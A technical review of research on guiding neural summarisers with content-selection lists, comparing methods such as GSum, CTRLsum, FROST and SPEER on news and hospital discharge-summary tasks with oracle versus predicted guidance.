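Unlike a business report built around required words, a summary can't invent its facts. A model that summarises from a list has to find each item in the source and report it correctly. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tried many ways of giving summarisers such lists. Most of them trained models far smaller than today's, so the scores are out of date. But several tested similar systems with no guidance, predicted guidance and oracle guidance, which helps to distinguish poor writing from poor content selection.

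### Blocking the copying of unselected words

The pointer-generator was a common type of neural summariser in 2018. At each step, it either generates a word from its vocabulary or copies one from the source, using attention weights (numbers that measure how relevant each source word is to the next word). These models copied too much. More than half of the words they copied came in runs of over ten words, compared with a tenth in human summaries.

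Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, added a separate selector that gives each source word *i* a probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of appearing in the human summary. If that probability is not above a threshold *ε*, the program sets the word's copying weight to zero:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} & \text{if } q_i > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

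Here *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of source word *i* at step *j*, and the program rescales the remaining weights after masking. Thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best, so the mask removed only words to which the selector gave a low probability.

The selector found just over 60% of the right words, and just over half of the words it chose were right. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the mask raised ROUGE-1 from 39.12 to 41.22. Three alternatives that included selection in the writer's training scored between 37.67 and 38.45, below the same model with no selector. In the headline experiments of Shen and colleagues, however, most forms of joint training beat separate training. This difference is probably partly because Shen and colleagues hid the unselected words from the writer, while this mask only prevents copying them. With the mask, the writer still receives the whole article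 and can generate an unselected word from its vocabulary. When Gehrmann and colleagues trained writers on the selected words alone, performance fell drastically.

They also tested whether a new selector could adapt an existing summariser to a different news source. A summariser trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 25.63 on articles from the *New York Times*. Adding a selector trained on 1,000 sentences from the *Times* raised the score to 30.62, and one trained on 100,000 raised it to 33.11. Training the whole system on the *Times* gave 47.38, so replacing only the selector recovered about a third of the difference.

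### Giving the writer a list to read

*GSum* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the summarization model its guidance as a second text, whereas a mask can only remove words. One encoder (a network that turns text into hidden states) reads the source and another reads the guidance. For each new word, the decoder attends first to the guidance, to identify which part of the source matters, and then to the source for the details.

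One study tested four kinds of guidance: important sentences, keywords, relations such as "Barack Obama, was born in, Hawaii", and summaries of similar articles. Three people rated the faithfulness of summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.12 without guidance and 2.39 with important sentences. The other three kinds also raised the average.

One of their examples shows how following guidance can make a summary false. The article was about a father in Sydney who gets his baby to sleep by stroking the baby's face with tissue paper. The retrieved guidance included a summary about a mother of two in Dorset who had won an award for photographing children. The model's summary began with a "mother-of-two from sydney" who had won that award.

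In *CTRLsum*, He, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) used a simpler design that puts keywords before the source text in the model's input. They took the training keywords from wording shared by the source and the reference summary, and dropped some at random because a model that always received the full list rarely used words from outside the source. After training, either a selector or the user can supply the keywords.

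Adherence was tested on 100 news articles by requesting a summary for each entity in turn. The requested entity appeared in 97.6% of the summaries when entities were drawn from the first three sentences of the article, and in 94.8% when they were drawn from the whole article. Without keywords, the underlying model's summaries mentioned only 61.4% and 29.0% of these entities, respectively. In a separate sample, annotators judged 99% of the summaries factually correct for important entities and 100% for unimportant ones.

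Each of those requests named a single entity. *PromptSum* (2023) tested requests for several entities at once and counted a summary as a success only if it mentioned them all. CTRLsum's success rate fell quickly as the number of entities grew. As with required words, some decline is inevitable. If misses were independent, a 94.8% success rate for each entity would mean a rate of about 77% for all five.

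*Controllable Abstractive Sentence Summarization with Guiding Entities* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that guarantees an entity appears in the summary. The program starts with the entity, writes backwards to the beginning of the sentence, and then forwards to the end. Given a sentence about the swearing-in of Sonia Sotomayor, it produced "Sotomayor becomes first Hispanic woman in U.S. Supreme Court". The guarantee covers only one entity per summary. In a small test with 30 source sentences, raters gave this method the highest score for informativeness, 4.32 out of 5. It scored 3.93 for grammar, compared with 4.22 for the best system.

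### Models that write their own plan

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model, FROST, to write a chain of entities as a plan and then write the summary from it, without a separate selector. For a two-sentence summary of the film *Frozen*, the chain lists "Frozen" and "Disney" for the first sentence, then "Princess Anna", "Kristoff" and "Snow Queen Elsa" for the second. A program creates the training data by extracting the entities from each reference summary and putting them in front of it.

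A user can replace the entity chain before FROST writes the summary. When given the chain from the reference summary, FROST wrote summaries whose entities matched those in the reference with an F1 score of 98.6% on one-sentence BBC summaries and 97.3% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The chains were short, averaging about three entities for the BBC and seven or eight for CNN and Daily Mail.

The position of the chain also made a difference. In a version that received the chain as part of its input, F1 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 97.4% when the chain came before the article and 82.4% when it came after. Narayan and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the input limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off chains that followed long articles.

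An entity's name doesn't specify what the summary should report about it. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses questions and answers to plan the summary. For a paragraph about a sports car, one question is "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and the answer is "Ford". To build plans for training, a program generates many questions from the reference summary and discards any that a question-answering model answers differently. It then keeps at most one question for each small claim and removes overlaps. In the Mustang example, this reduced 18 questions to four.

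They compared several ways of using such plans. The table gives results for Wikipedia introductions written from web pages and summaries of TV episodes written from transcripts. Adherence measures how well the text answers the questions in the system's own plan, and coverage measures how well it answers questions drawn from the reference text. Faithfulness is the percentage of sentences that an automatic checker judged supported by the source.

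| System | Wikipedia: adherence | Wikipedia: coverage | Wikipedia: faithfulness | TV: adherence | TV: coverage | TV: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | – | 23.0 | 56.1 | – | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Separate planner and writer | 79.5 | 17.8 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| One model, whole plan first | 82.9 | 19.2 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| One model, one sentence at a time | 80.4 | 18.8 | 64.4 | 70.8 | 7.6 | 20.8 |

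Planning one sentence at a time made the text more faithful but did not improve coverage, and on the Wikipedia task coverage was lower than with no plan. For long outputs with many facts, such as the TV summaries, the model also followed a short plan for the next sentence much more easily than a long plan for the whole text.

The system with a separate planner did worst because its plans were poor. Its writer followed them about as closely as the single model that planned everything first followed its own. On the Wikipedia task, the separate planner's plans had a ROUGE score of 24.3 against the reference plans, compared with 45.4 for the single model's. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting a plan from the source alone. That explanation is incomplete, because the single model also has only the source when it begins its plan. Learning to write the summary may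 have helped the single model plan better.

*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) presents a later system. One version generates its own questions, and another copies them from the input.

### Marking passages in the source

Markers in the source can identify the exact passages to use. *Incorporating Question Answering-Based Signals into Abstractive Summarization via Salient Span Selection* (2021) places special markers before and after each important passage. The model isn't forced to use the marked text, but learns to because marked content tends to appear in the reference summaries. It also learns to add unmarked content, since the references contain some information that the marked passages do not.

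*Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) defines a stricter task, in which the summary must convey everything in the marked passages and nothing else. This requires precision as well as recall, and models sometimes lost precision by adding unmarked content from nearby sentences. Word overlap is a poor measure of such errors because a fluent summary often has to borrow words from the context. For example, if a marked passage is "he resigned on Friday", the summary needs a name from an earlier sentence. The researchers therefore also checked the content by hand.

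*SummHelper* (2023) uses a model trained on this task in a tool that lets people and software write summaries together. Adams and colleagues later added marks to clinical notes in an experiment on hospital summaries.

By 2025, researchers often prompted a language model to choose the passages. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes the practical difficulties. A model told to copy passages word for word sometimes changes them, so a program must search the source for the closest match. Asking for sentence numbers avoids this problem but rules out selecting part of a sentence. Having the model repeat the whole source with marks added requires generating too much text when documents are long. Constrained decoding could force exact copying, but users can't add it to models available only through a company's online service.

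### Is the list bad, or the writer?

When guidance fails to improve a summary, the writer may be failing to use a good list, or the selector may be failing to produce one. Testing with an oracle list helps show which. If the oracle list barely improves the summary, the problem is in the writer. If the oracle list helps a lot but a predicted list helps little, the problem is in the selector.

The table compares ROUGE-1 scores from three of these studies. The last column is the share of the possible gain that the predicted guidance achieved:

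$$\frac{\text{predicted} - \text{none}}{\text{oracle} - \text{none}}$$

| Guidance and material | None | Predicted | Oracle | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSum, sentences, CNN and Daily Mail | 41.58 | 43.78 | 55.18 | 16% |
| GSum, keywords, CNN and Daily Mail | 41.58 | 42.21 | 45.08 | 18% |
| GSum, relations, CNN and Daily Mail | 41.58 | 41.40 | 45.96 | below zero |
| GSum, similar summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 41.58 | 40.88 | 43.69 | below zero |
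| CTRLsum, keywords, CNN and Daily Mail | 44.24 | 45.65 | 64.65 | 7% |
| CTRLsum, keywords, scientific papers | 45.16 | 46.91 | 56.08 | 16% |
| CTRLsum, keywords, patents | 45.83 | 45.80 | 55.19 | none |
| FROST, entity chain, CNN and Daily Mail | 44.05 | 45.11 | 61.85 | 6% |
| FROST, entity chain, BBC | 47.56 | 47.80 | 58.24 | 2% |

Every writer did better with an oracle list, but predicted guidance never achieved even a fifth of that gain. FROST's entity scores fit the same pattern. On the BBC summaries, its F1 against the reference entities was 55.5% with its own chains, only two points above the model without a plan, and 98.6% with oracle chains. The selectors were also hard to improve. *Text Summarization with Oracle Expectation* (2022) gave GSum's selector better training labels, which raised ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, by 0.37 points.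 In the original GSum experiments, the ROUGE-L gap between predicted and oracle sentences was 11.4 points.

However, these gaps exaggerate how much a better selector could achieve, because oracle guidance includes some of the reference's wording as well as its content. GSum's oracle sentences pasted together get a ROUGE-1 score of 55.76, slightly higher than the summaries written from them. CTRLsum's oracle keywords score 52.70 as a bare list on CNN and Daily Mail articles, higher than any summaries in the table written with predicted guidance.

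Some oracle lists also contain items that no selector could have found. In the BBC collection, 69% of the test summaries mention an entity that is missing from the article, perhaps because the journalist knew it already. Using the oracle chain instead of FROST's own raised ROUGE-1 by 12.8 points for these summaries, but by only 5.2 points for the rest, whose entities all appear in the article.

Readers may not notice the benefit of oracle keywords. He and colleagues had people rate the relevance of CNN and Daily Mail summaries from 1 to 5. The average was 4.7 with oracle keywords, 4.6 with predicted keywords and 4.7 with no keywords, even though oracle keywords raised ROUGE-1 by about 20 points compared with no keywords. The raters were not experts, and He and colleagues warn that such ratings can be unreliable. Even so, much of the ROUGE-1 gain probably reflects similarity to one particular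 human summary.

A small gap between results with predicted and oracle guidance can also mean that the model makes little use of its guidance. When Dou and colleagues trained GSum on predicted sentences instead of oracle ones, it scored 41.61 with predicted guidance and only 43.07 with oracle guidance. The predicted sentences in training were often poor, so the model learned to rely on them less. Training on oracle sentences gave better results even when the guidance in use was predicted, so in this case the benefit of relying more on the guidance outweighed the mismatch between training and use.

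### Editing the plan by hand

*Text-Blueprint* (2023) is a web tool for editing question-and-answer plans. Users can change a question or answer to make the summary more relevant or faithful, and add or remove pairs to control its length.

FROST's examples show that a model can follow an edited plan and still get the facts wrong. One article reported a warning about oil companies by Lord Browne, the former head of BP. When the researchers replaced the entity chain with "Brent Crude" and "Unions", the new summary included both entities but invented a connection between them, attributing the warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

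Edits can also produce plans unlike any in the training data. Shen and colleagues found that their biography generator could handle most combinations of selected facts, but removing the date of birth, which almost every training biography included, could make the text unnatural.

The most useful edit to FROST's plans was deleting entities that did not appear in the article, which a program can do automatically. Narayan and colleagues tested this on two models, one trained on all the BBC summaries and the other only on those whose entities all appeared in the article. People then rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 for 50 articles of each kind.

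| Training summaries | Entities in the test reference | Summary entities found in the article, before and after | Human faithfulness rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All in the article | 75% → 94% | 4.13 → 4.09 |
| All | Some not in the article | 36% → 75% | 3.31 → 3.53 |
| Filtered | All in the article | 81% → 94% | 4.19 → 4.41 |
| Filtered | Some not in the article | 49% → 83% | 3.55 → 3.85 |

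Deletion greatly increased the share of entities that came from the article. Human ratings improved in three of the four cases, but none of the four changes was statistically significant with so few articles. In the second row, a quarter of the entities in the summaries still did not appear in the article after the edit. The program had removed all such entities from the plan, so the writer must have added them.

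Such an edit can also remove a true statement and lead to a doubtful one. In a story about a footballer called Luke Leahy, FROST's chain included "Liam Leahy" and "two", and its summary reported a two-year deal. The program deleted "Liam" and "two" because neither was in the article. The new summary omitted the wrong first name, but also the length of the contract, which was correct according to the human summary. It also added that Leahy had joined "on a free transfer", a claim that a check of names, dates and numbers would not cover.

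### Summaries about one person or organisation

CTRLsum mentioned the requested entity in about 95% of its summaries, but a summary can mention an entity without being about it. *ENTSUM* (Maddela, Kulkarni and Preoţiuc-Pietro, 2022) is a stricter test built from 645 *New York Times* articles. Annotators chose the people and organisations that mattered in each article, marked the sentences relevant to each entity, picked the most important of those sentences and wrote a summary from them. This produced 2,788 summaries, each about one entity.

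| System | What it used to select content | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CTRLsum | Entity name | 32.50 |
| First three sentences of the article | Nothing about the entity | 34.44 |
| GSum | Nothing about the entity | 40.29 |
| GSum, adapted | Entity name | 51.71 |
| GSum, adapted | Sentences that mention the entity | 61.45 |
| First three sentences that mention the entity | Software that finds mentions | 68.41 |
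| First three relevant sentences | Annotators' choice of relevant sentences | 75.67 |
| First three summary sentences | Annotators' choice of sentences for the summary | 85.22 |

CTRLsum scored lower than systems that were not given the requested entity. Maddela and colleagues had retrained it with names as keywords instead of the original's broader mix of content words, which may have weakened its control. The adapted GSum did much better, especially when guided by whole sentences. These contain information about the entity, so the model has less content to select.

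The summaries in the last three rows consist entirely of copied sentences. Copying scores so well partly because the annotators stayed close to the articles, and fewer than 1% of the words in their summaries are new. All three rows share this advantage, so the rise from 68.41 to 85.22 comes from better selection. This rise is an oracle gap for the selector alone, since no writer affects the scores.

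In *ENTSUMV2*, Mehra, Xie and colleagues (2023) had annotators write shorter summaries, averaging 46 words instead of 81, and tested Flan-T5, a small model that could follow written instructions. When they gave it the whole article and asked for a summary about the entity, it scored 25.3 ROUGE-1, lower than the 28.8 for copying the article's first three sentences. When a program first picked out the sentences about the entity, the score rose to 52.1, so a separate selection step took this model from failing at the task to doing it fairly well. A current model would very probably do much better with the full article than Flan-T5 did.

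Human raters also scored summaries from Flan-T5 and two specially trained models, all of which were either trained for the task or given help finding the entity's sentences. The summaries stayed on the requested entity, with average scores between 4.58 and 4.85 out of 5, but they left out important facts about it, and their average scores for completeness were only between 3.06 and 3.71.

### Adding keyphrases to a prompt

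With a prompted language model, the guidance can be ordinary text in the prompt. *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization* (2024) introduces SigExt, a small selector that splits the document into phrases, predicts all at once which ones are important, and adds the chosen phrases to the prompt. Users can control how many phrases it selects.

SigExt is based on Longformer, a transformer for long texts, and runs on a single graphics processor. The language model that writes the summary needs no further training, so the same selector works with different models. The researchers report better summaries from several of them. They also trained a general version on seven datasets for new kinds of documents. By contrast, Gehrmann and colleagues needed at least some examples from the *New York Times* to adapt their selector.

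Keyphrases help only if the selector chooses content better than the summarization model would on its own, and in several cases in the older studies it did not. Predicted relations and similar summaries slightly lowered GSum's scores, and predicted keywords did not improve CTRLsum's results on patents. Stronger models leave less room for improvement. In Lin and Zeldes's test, GPT-4's own list of entities brought no overall improvement. SigExt has an advantage over such a list because it learns from examples what people include in summaries. That advantage is greatest when an organisation has many summaries of the kind it wants, and smallest when readers want something those summaries leave out.

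## The hospital-summary experiment: a separate selector against a language model

Hospitals have many examples for training a selector, because clinicians write a summary for every patient they discharge. Adams and colleagues used about 167,000 admissions to compare a small trained selector with two language models that chose their own content. They then measured how closely the models followed the selector's choices and whether following them improved the summaries.

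### Finding 27 concepts among 473

The models had to write the "brief hospital course", the section of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay and why. A typical admission in the training data has 28 notes totaling 11,000 tokens, which the clinician summarized in about 12 sentences. All the training data came from one large New York hospital between 2020 and 2023.

Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so the notes are repetitive. A program found an average of 1,666 mentions of problems, treatments and tests in the notes for each admission, but 36 in the clinician's summary. Tests made up 37% of the mentions in the notes and 17% of those in the summaries, so clinicians leave out tests more often than problems or treatments.

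Many mentions are different names for the same thing. The researchers merged them into concept groups and labelled the groups as follows:

1. A network trained on medical synonyms turns each mention into a vector, so that terms with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The program links two mentions if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The researchers chose this threshold by labelling 1,000 pairs by hand.
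3. Mentions connected by any chain of links form one group.
4. A group counts as salient if at least one of its mentions matches a mention in the clinician's summary.

An average admission has 473 groups, of which 5.7%, or about 27, are salient. The grouping is fairly loose. In one of the paper's examples, "WBC count" (white blood cell count) and "leukocytosis" (a high white cell count) are in the same group, so a summary that reports a normal count could match a summary that reports a high count.

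The selector has 279 million parameters and, like SigExt, is built on Longformer. For each group, it averages the hidden states of all the mentions and adds information about how often the group appears. One more transformer layer then compares the groups with each other, so the probability that the selector gives each group of being salient depends on the other groups too. A selector that rejected every group would be right 94.3% of the time, so the researchers evaluated it by precision and recall instead of accuracy.

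### Four ways to write the summary

The writers were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β, two open models from 2023 with about 25 times as many parameters as the selector. Adams and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version for each of these conditions:

- **No guidance.** The model receives the notes and an instruction to write the summary.
- **List in the prompt.** The selected concepts follow the notes, sorted into problems, treatments and tests, and the instruction is to use only these.
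- **Marks in the source.** Double braces surround every mention of a selected concept in the notes. Only Zephyr was tested this way.
- **Marks and sentence plans.** The notes have the same marks, and before each sentence the model copies out the marked mentions that it is about to use. This is the full SPEER method, which stands for "Sentence-level Planning via Embedded Entity Retrieval".

The marks are meant to keep the model's attention on what the notes report about each concept, information that a bare list lacks. The sentence plans are meant to help the model keep track of which concepts it has already covered, since some summaries contain more than 100.

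Here is an invented example of marked notes:

```
Admitted with fever and cough. Chest film shows {{pneumonia}}.
Started {{ceftriaxone}}. Mild rash on left arm, no treatment.
Day 2: new {{atrial fibrillation}}, given {{metoprolol}}.
```

SPEER's output for these notes could look like this:

```
Entities 1: {{pneumonia}} {{ceftriaxone}}
Sentence 1: The patient had pneumonia and received ceftriaxone.
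Entities 2: {{atrial fibrillation}} {{metoprolol}}
Sentence 2: On day 2 she developed atrial fibrillation and started metoprolol.
```

A program then deletes the entity lines and joins the sentences. The selector has left out the rash, but the writer determines, one sentence at a time, the order of the other concepts and which of them share a sentence. The lists and marks were oracle guidance in training. At test time they came from the selector, and SPEER wrote its own plans from the marks.

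Even the condition without guidance included some explicit selection. Mistral and Zephyr could take in only 8,192 tokens, so in every condition another classifier first removed the sections of the notes that seemed least useful. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a finer selection step to a coarse one.

### The selector's choices and how closely the writers followed them

Adams and colleagues compared the selector with the unguided models on about 1,000 admissions from 2010 to 2014, when the same hospital had a different record system. They varied the selector's threshold and plotted its precision against its recall. The points for unguided Mistral and Zephyr both fell well below this curve. The selector could therefore find the same share of the clinicians' concepts as either model while choosing fewer concepts that the clinicians had left out.

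They measured adherence on about 1,000 admissions from the same years as the training data. The table compares the concepts in each summary with those the selector chose:

| Condition | Mistral: recall | Mistral: precision | Zephyr: recall | Zephyr: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| List in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Marks in the source | – | – | 0.58 | 0.68 |
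| SPEER | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

When the prompt included a list of concepts and an instruction to use only those, the models still left out about 40% of the list, and about 30% of the concepts they mentioned were not on it. SPEER did somewhat better on both measures.

The first row shows that the models would have mentioned many of these concepts anyway. Zephyr included 44% of the selector's choices without seeing them, so a list could at most have added the other 56%. The net share of those that it did add is

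$$\frac{0.620 - 0.443}{1 - 0.443} \approx 0.32$$

For Mistral, the share is 0.35. The prompted list therefore made the models include about a third of the selected concepts they would otherwise have omitted. SPEER raised the share to about two fifths for both models.

### Coverage and false statements

The next table gives averages over three test sets. Two are the New York hospital sets, and the third has 900 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from another hospital. Coverage here excludes concepts in the clinician's summary that are missing from the notes. ClinDistill is an automatic score for each sentence's faithfulness, with no fixed range. Higher scores are better.

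| Model and condition | Coverage | Hallucination rate | ClinDistill | ROUGE-1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no guidance | 0.339 | 12.6% | 0.886 | 31.9 | 197 |
| Mistral, list in the prompt | 0.401 | 15.1% | 0.683 | 33.9 | 251 |
| Mistral, SPEER | 0.430 | 7.8% | 0.947 | 33.9 | 234 |
| Zephyr, no guidance | 0.386 | 13.8% | 0.789 | 33.7 | 257 |
| Zephyr, list in the prompt | 0.415 | 13.2% | 0.633 | 34.0 | 267 |
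| Zephyr, SPEER | 0.439 | 8.4% | 0.907 | 34.1 | 267 |

Both kinds of guidance raised coverage, and SPEER also reduced hallucinations by about 40%. The coverage gains were moderate, and even with SPEER the summaries missed more than half of the clinicians' concepts. SPEER raised Zephyr's coverage by 5.3 points. Without guidance, Zephyr's coverage was 4.7 points higher than Mistral's, so the choice of language model mattered almost as much as the selector.

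Adams and colleagues conclude that content selection for long clinical summaries is best treated as a separate task from wording, with its own models, architectures and training objectives. They also report that a list in the prompt makes summaries less faithful across test sets and models.

The hallucination rates only partly support that second claim. With a prompted list, Mistral's average rose from 12.6% to 15.1%, but Zephyr's fell from 13.8% to 13.2%. (The paper's text gives 13.2% for both Zephyr conditions, which does not match its table.) Across the six combinations of model and test set, the rate rose in three and fell in three. Zephyr's small difference could also be noise, because scores varied considerably between saved versions of the same model. The researchers averaged each score over four versions for this reason.

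The ClinDistill scores support the claim better. The table lists them by test set. The values for Zephyr on the 2010–2014 set with a list and with SPEER are calculated from the published averages.

| Test set | Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | SPEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Mistral | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| MIMIC-III | Zephyr | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| New York, 2020–2023 | Mistral | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
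| New York, 2020–2023 | Zephyr | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| New York, 2010–2014 | Mistral | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| New York, 2010–2014 | Zephyr | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The prompted list lowered the score in all six rows. This fits the researchers' warning that a model given a bare list may make too little use of the notes, and the hallucination rate would not reflect most of the resulting errors.

SPEER's improvement in average scores comes mostly from MIMIC-III. On the 2010–2014 set, both models scored lower with SPEER than with no guidance.

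ClinDistill is an imperfect metric. The researchers trained it to imitate a combination of earlier faithfulness metrics, and Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, reports that existing metrics miss many of the errors that clinicians find in such summaries, including false claims and critical omissions. No clinician scored the summaries for these tables. SPEER's hallucination rate is also lower partly because the model copies terms from the notes before writing each sentence, which leads it to mention fewer terms that the notes lack.

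### Where the improvement came from

SPEER differs from the unguided condition in several ways at once. Zephyr's results on the 2020–2023 set separate some of them:

| Condition | Coverage | Hallucination rate | ROUGE-1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.516 | 17.6% | 48.1 | 168 |
| List in the prompt | 0.582 | 15.2% | 49.3 | 203 |
| Marks in the source | 0.574 | 14.7% | 50.5 | 191 |
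| SPEER | 0.588 | 12.2% | 48.3 | 188 |

The marks account for 5.8 of the 7.2 points that SPEER added to coverage, so most of that gain came from the selector. The marks and the sentence plans each accounted for about half of the fall in hallucinations. Planning lowered ROUGE-1 compared with marks alone, but SPEER still scored no lower than the unguided model, either here or on average.

Adding the plans raised adherence recall by ten points, from 0.58 to 0.68, but coverage by only 1.4 points. Either the clinician had not mentioned most of the additional concepts, or the plans also made Zephyr drop some correct concepts that the selector had missed. Either way, following this selector more closely brought little further benefit.

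The experiment did not test a model that wrote sentence plans without the selector's marks and chose their content itself, as FROST did when it planned entities for news summaries. Such plans might have reduced hallucinations just as much.

Some of SPEER's gain in coverage may also come from longer summaries, which have more room for the right concepts. Mistral's coverage rose by 27% with SPEER, but its summaries became 19% longer, so coverage per token rose by only about 7%. Zephyr's coverage rose by 14% and its length by 4%. The best evidence that length does not explain the whole gain is Zephyr's result on the 2010–2014 set, where SPEER's summaries covered more of the concepts than the unguided ones (0.424 against 0.399) in fewer tokens (an average of 249 against 269).

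The guidance may have caused some of the difference in length. Adams and colleagues suggest that a guided model has a clear stopping point once it has used all the selected concepts. Adams found that error rates rise as summaries get longer, so length probably didn't help SPEER's faithfulness scores.

The selector also appears to have processed more of the notes than the writers did. It processed long records in chunks of up to 16,384 tokens, while the writers received at most 8,192 tokens after coarse filtering. In MIMIC-III, where an average record has 163 notes and 44,000 tokens, the writers received less than a fifth of the text. When an unguided model omits a concept because it never received the relevant section, the omission still counts against it in the comparison with the selector.

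This may also explain an odd result on MIMIC-III. The prompted list barely changed coverage there (from 0.230 to 0.236 for Mistral and from 0.245 to 0.247 for Zephyr), while SPEER raised it to 0.302 and 0.306. Adams and colleagues think SPEER works better on unfamiliar records because the writer only has to find the braces, instead of connecting each listed item to the right part of the notes. Another possible reason is that a list could name concepts from sections the filter had removed, leaving the writer without the notes' information about them. SPEER avoids this problem because it marks concepts only in text that the writer receives.

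### When the selector and the test share their labels

The selector learned to predict which concept groups match the clinician's summary, and the coverage score counts exactly these matches. Mistral and Zephyr learned the broader task of predicting every word of the summary, so only the selector was trained specifically for what the precision-recall curve measures.

This is partly the advantage the theory predicts for a selector when a language model falls short of its lowest possible loss. But the selector also had much more training. If its 100,000 training steps drew on the full training set, it went through the data almost ten times, compared with about 1.4 times for the writers. More training might not have helped the writers much, since their scores stopped improving during the final stage.

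Shared labels are a bigger problem if the labels are wrong. A concept with many names in the notes has more chances to match something in the summary by accident. The selector uses each concept's frequency as an input, so it could learn to favour such concepts whether or not they matter medically. It would then get a higher coverage score for repeating the matching program's errors.

A correct match can also be a poor guide for the writer. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split 200 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into 33,522 facts and used a language model to check each fact against the earlier notes. The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts. The rest included decisions made at discharge, follow-up plans and the physicians' conclusions. The study used complete discharge summaries, so the notes may well support a larger share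 of the facts in the hospital course alone.

The coverage score leaves out concepts that never appear in the notes, but this does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the notes mention metoprolol, and the physician writes in the summary that the dose should double from tomorrow. Metoprolol counts as salient because it is in the notes, but the notes don't contain the dose change that made it worth mentioning. A writer that has to mention metoprolol must therefore report something else about it or invent something.

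A later study, *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the source of the labels can matter. The researchers used labels from GPT-5-mini to train a small selector to predict which sentences in a patient's notes would be reflected in the clinician's summary. They compared the selector with GPT-5-mini prompted to make the same predictions without seeing the summary.

Two physicians then labelled 300 of the test sentences. Each score below is the probability that a random salient sentence ranks above a random non-salient one, so chance is 0.5.

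| Sentences that count as salient | Source of the labels | Selector | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly stated in the summary or related to it | GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Directly stated in the summary or related to it | Physicians | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Directly stated in the summary | GPT-5-mini | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Directly stated in the summary | Physicians | 0.85 | 0.69 |

On the broader definition, the selector was slightly ahead of the language model on the labels the selector had learned to predict and slightly behind on the physicians' labels, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the narrower definition, which is closer to the SPEER study's, the selector kept a large lead. With the physicians' labels, that lead was significant on a second measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but not on the measure in the table.

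Shared labels can therefore make a selector look a little better than it is, but they probably do not explain all of its advantage. The physicians' labels still record only what one clinician's summary contained, not what it should have contained.

### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with a newer model. The outcome is hard to predict because newer models would probably do better both with and without a selector's list. By 2026, the best models could include nearly every word from lists of 500, so they would probably follow a list of 27 concepts much more closely than Mistral did. But they may also select content better on their own, which would leave the selector less to add. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of the question.

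*MedCT* (2025) reports a blind comparison of hospital-course summaries written by a 70-billion-parameter model with and without a list of medical entities in the prompt. Nine experienced hospital doctors rated summaries of 91 Chinese records on six aspects. The average total score was 26.15 out of 30 without the list and 26.36 with it. Completeness hardly changed, from 4.19 to 4.20 out of 5, while "clinical depth" rose from 4.07 to 4.19 and clarity fell from 4.45 to 4.40.

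That list contained every entity that a program had found in the input, so nothing was selected. The inputs were also short, averaging 3,545 Chinese characters, so there was less to choose from than in 28 notes. The experiment suggests that giving a large model a list of the entities in a short record helps little, but a trained selector could still help with a long one.

In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) had several copies of a language model act as medical specialists and vote on which diagnoses were correct. The model then wrote the hospital course from the notes and the accepted diagnoses. GPT-5-mini ranked the results against those of seven other methods. For clinical reasoning, the panel's average rank with Llama 3.1 70B was 2.49, compared with 3.24 for a single model (lower is better). With GPT-OSS-20B, the panel ranked slightly worse than the single model (3.55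 compared with 3.48), even though the panel's diagnoses were clearly more accurate.

A better list therefore led to a better summary with one writer but not with the other. The study has no clearly unguided condition, so it can't show whether a list was better than none. The panel also had an easier task than a selector that starts from the notes alone, because some of the candidate diagnoses came from the discharge summary itself, mixed with wrong ones.

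Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, tried giving the writing model only whole sentences selected from the source. With Llama 3.2 3B on hospital courses from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection, BLEU-2 (based on pairs of words) fell from 7.17 to 5.61, while ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 10.65 to 11.30. On a second dataset of conversations between doctors and patients, all four scores fell. The complete system did much better than the plain model on both datasets, but it also checked its draft against the source and corrected it.

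This is weak evidence against selection, because the selector was not trained on what clinicians include. It scored each sentence by the average attention among the sentence's own words. The published formula may also contain a mistake. The attention weights from each word add up to one, so the formula, taken literally, gives every sentence the same score. Either the program used a different calculation or its selection was close to arbitrary.

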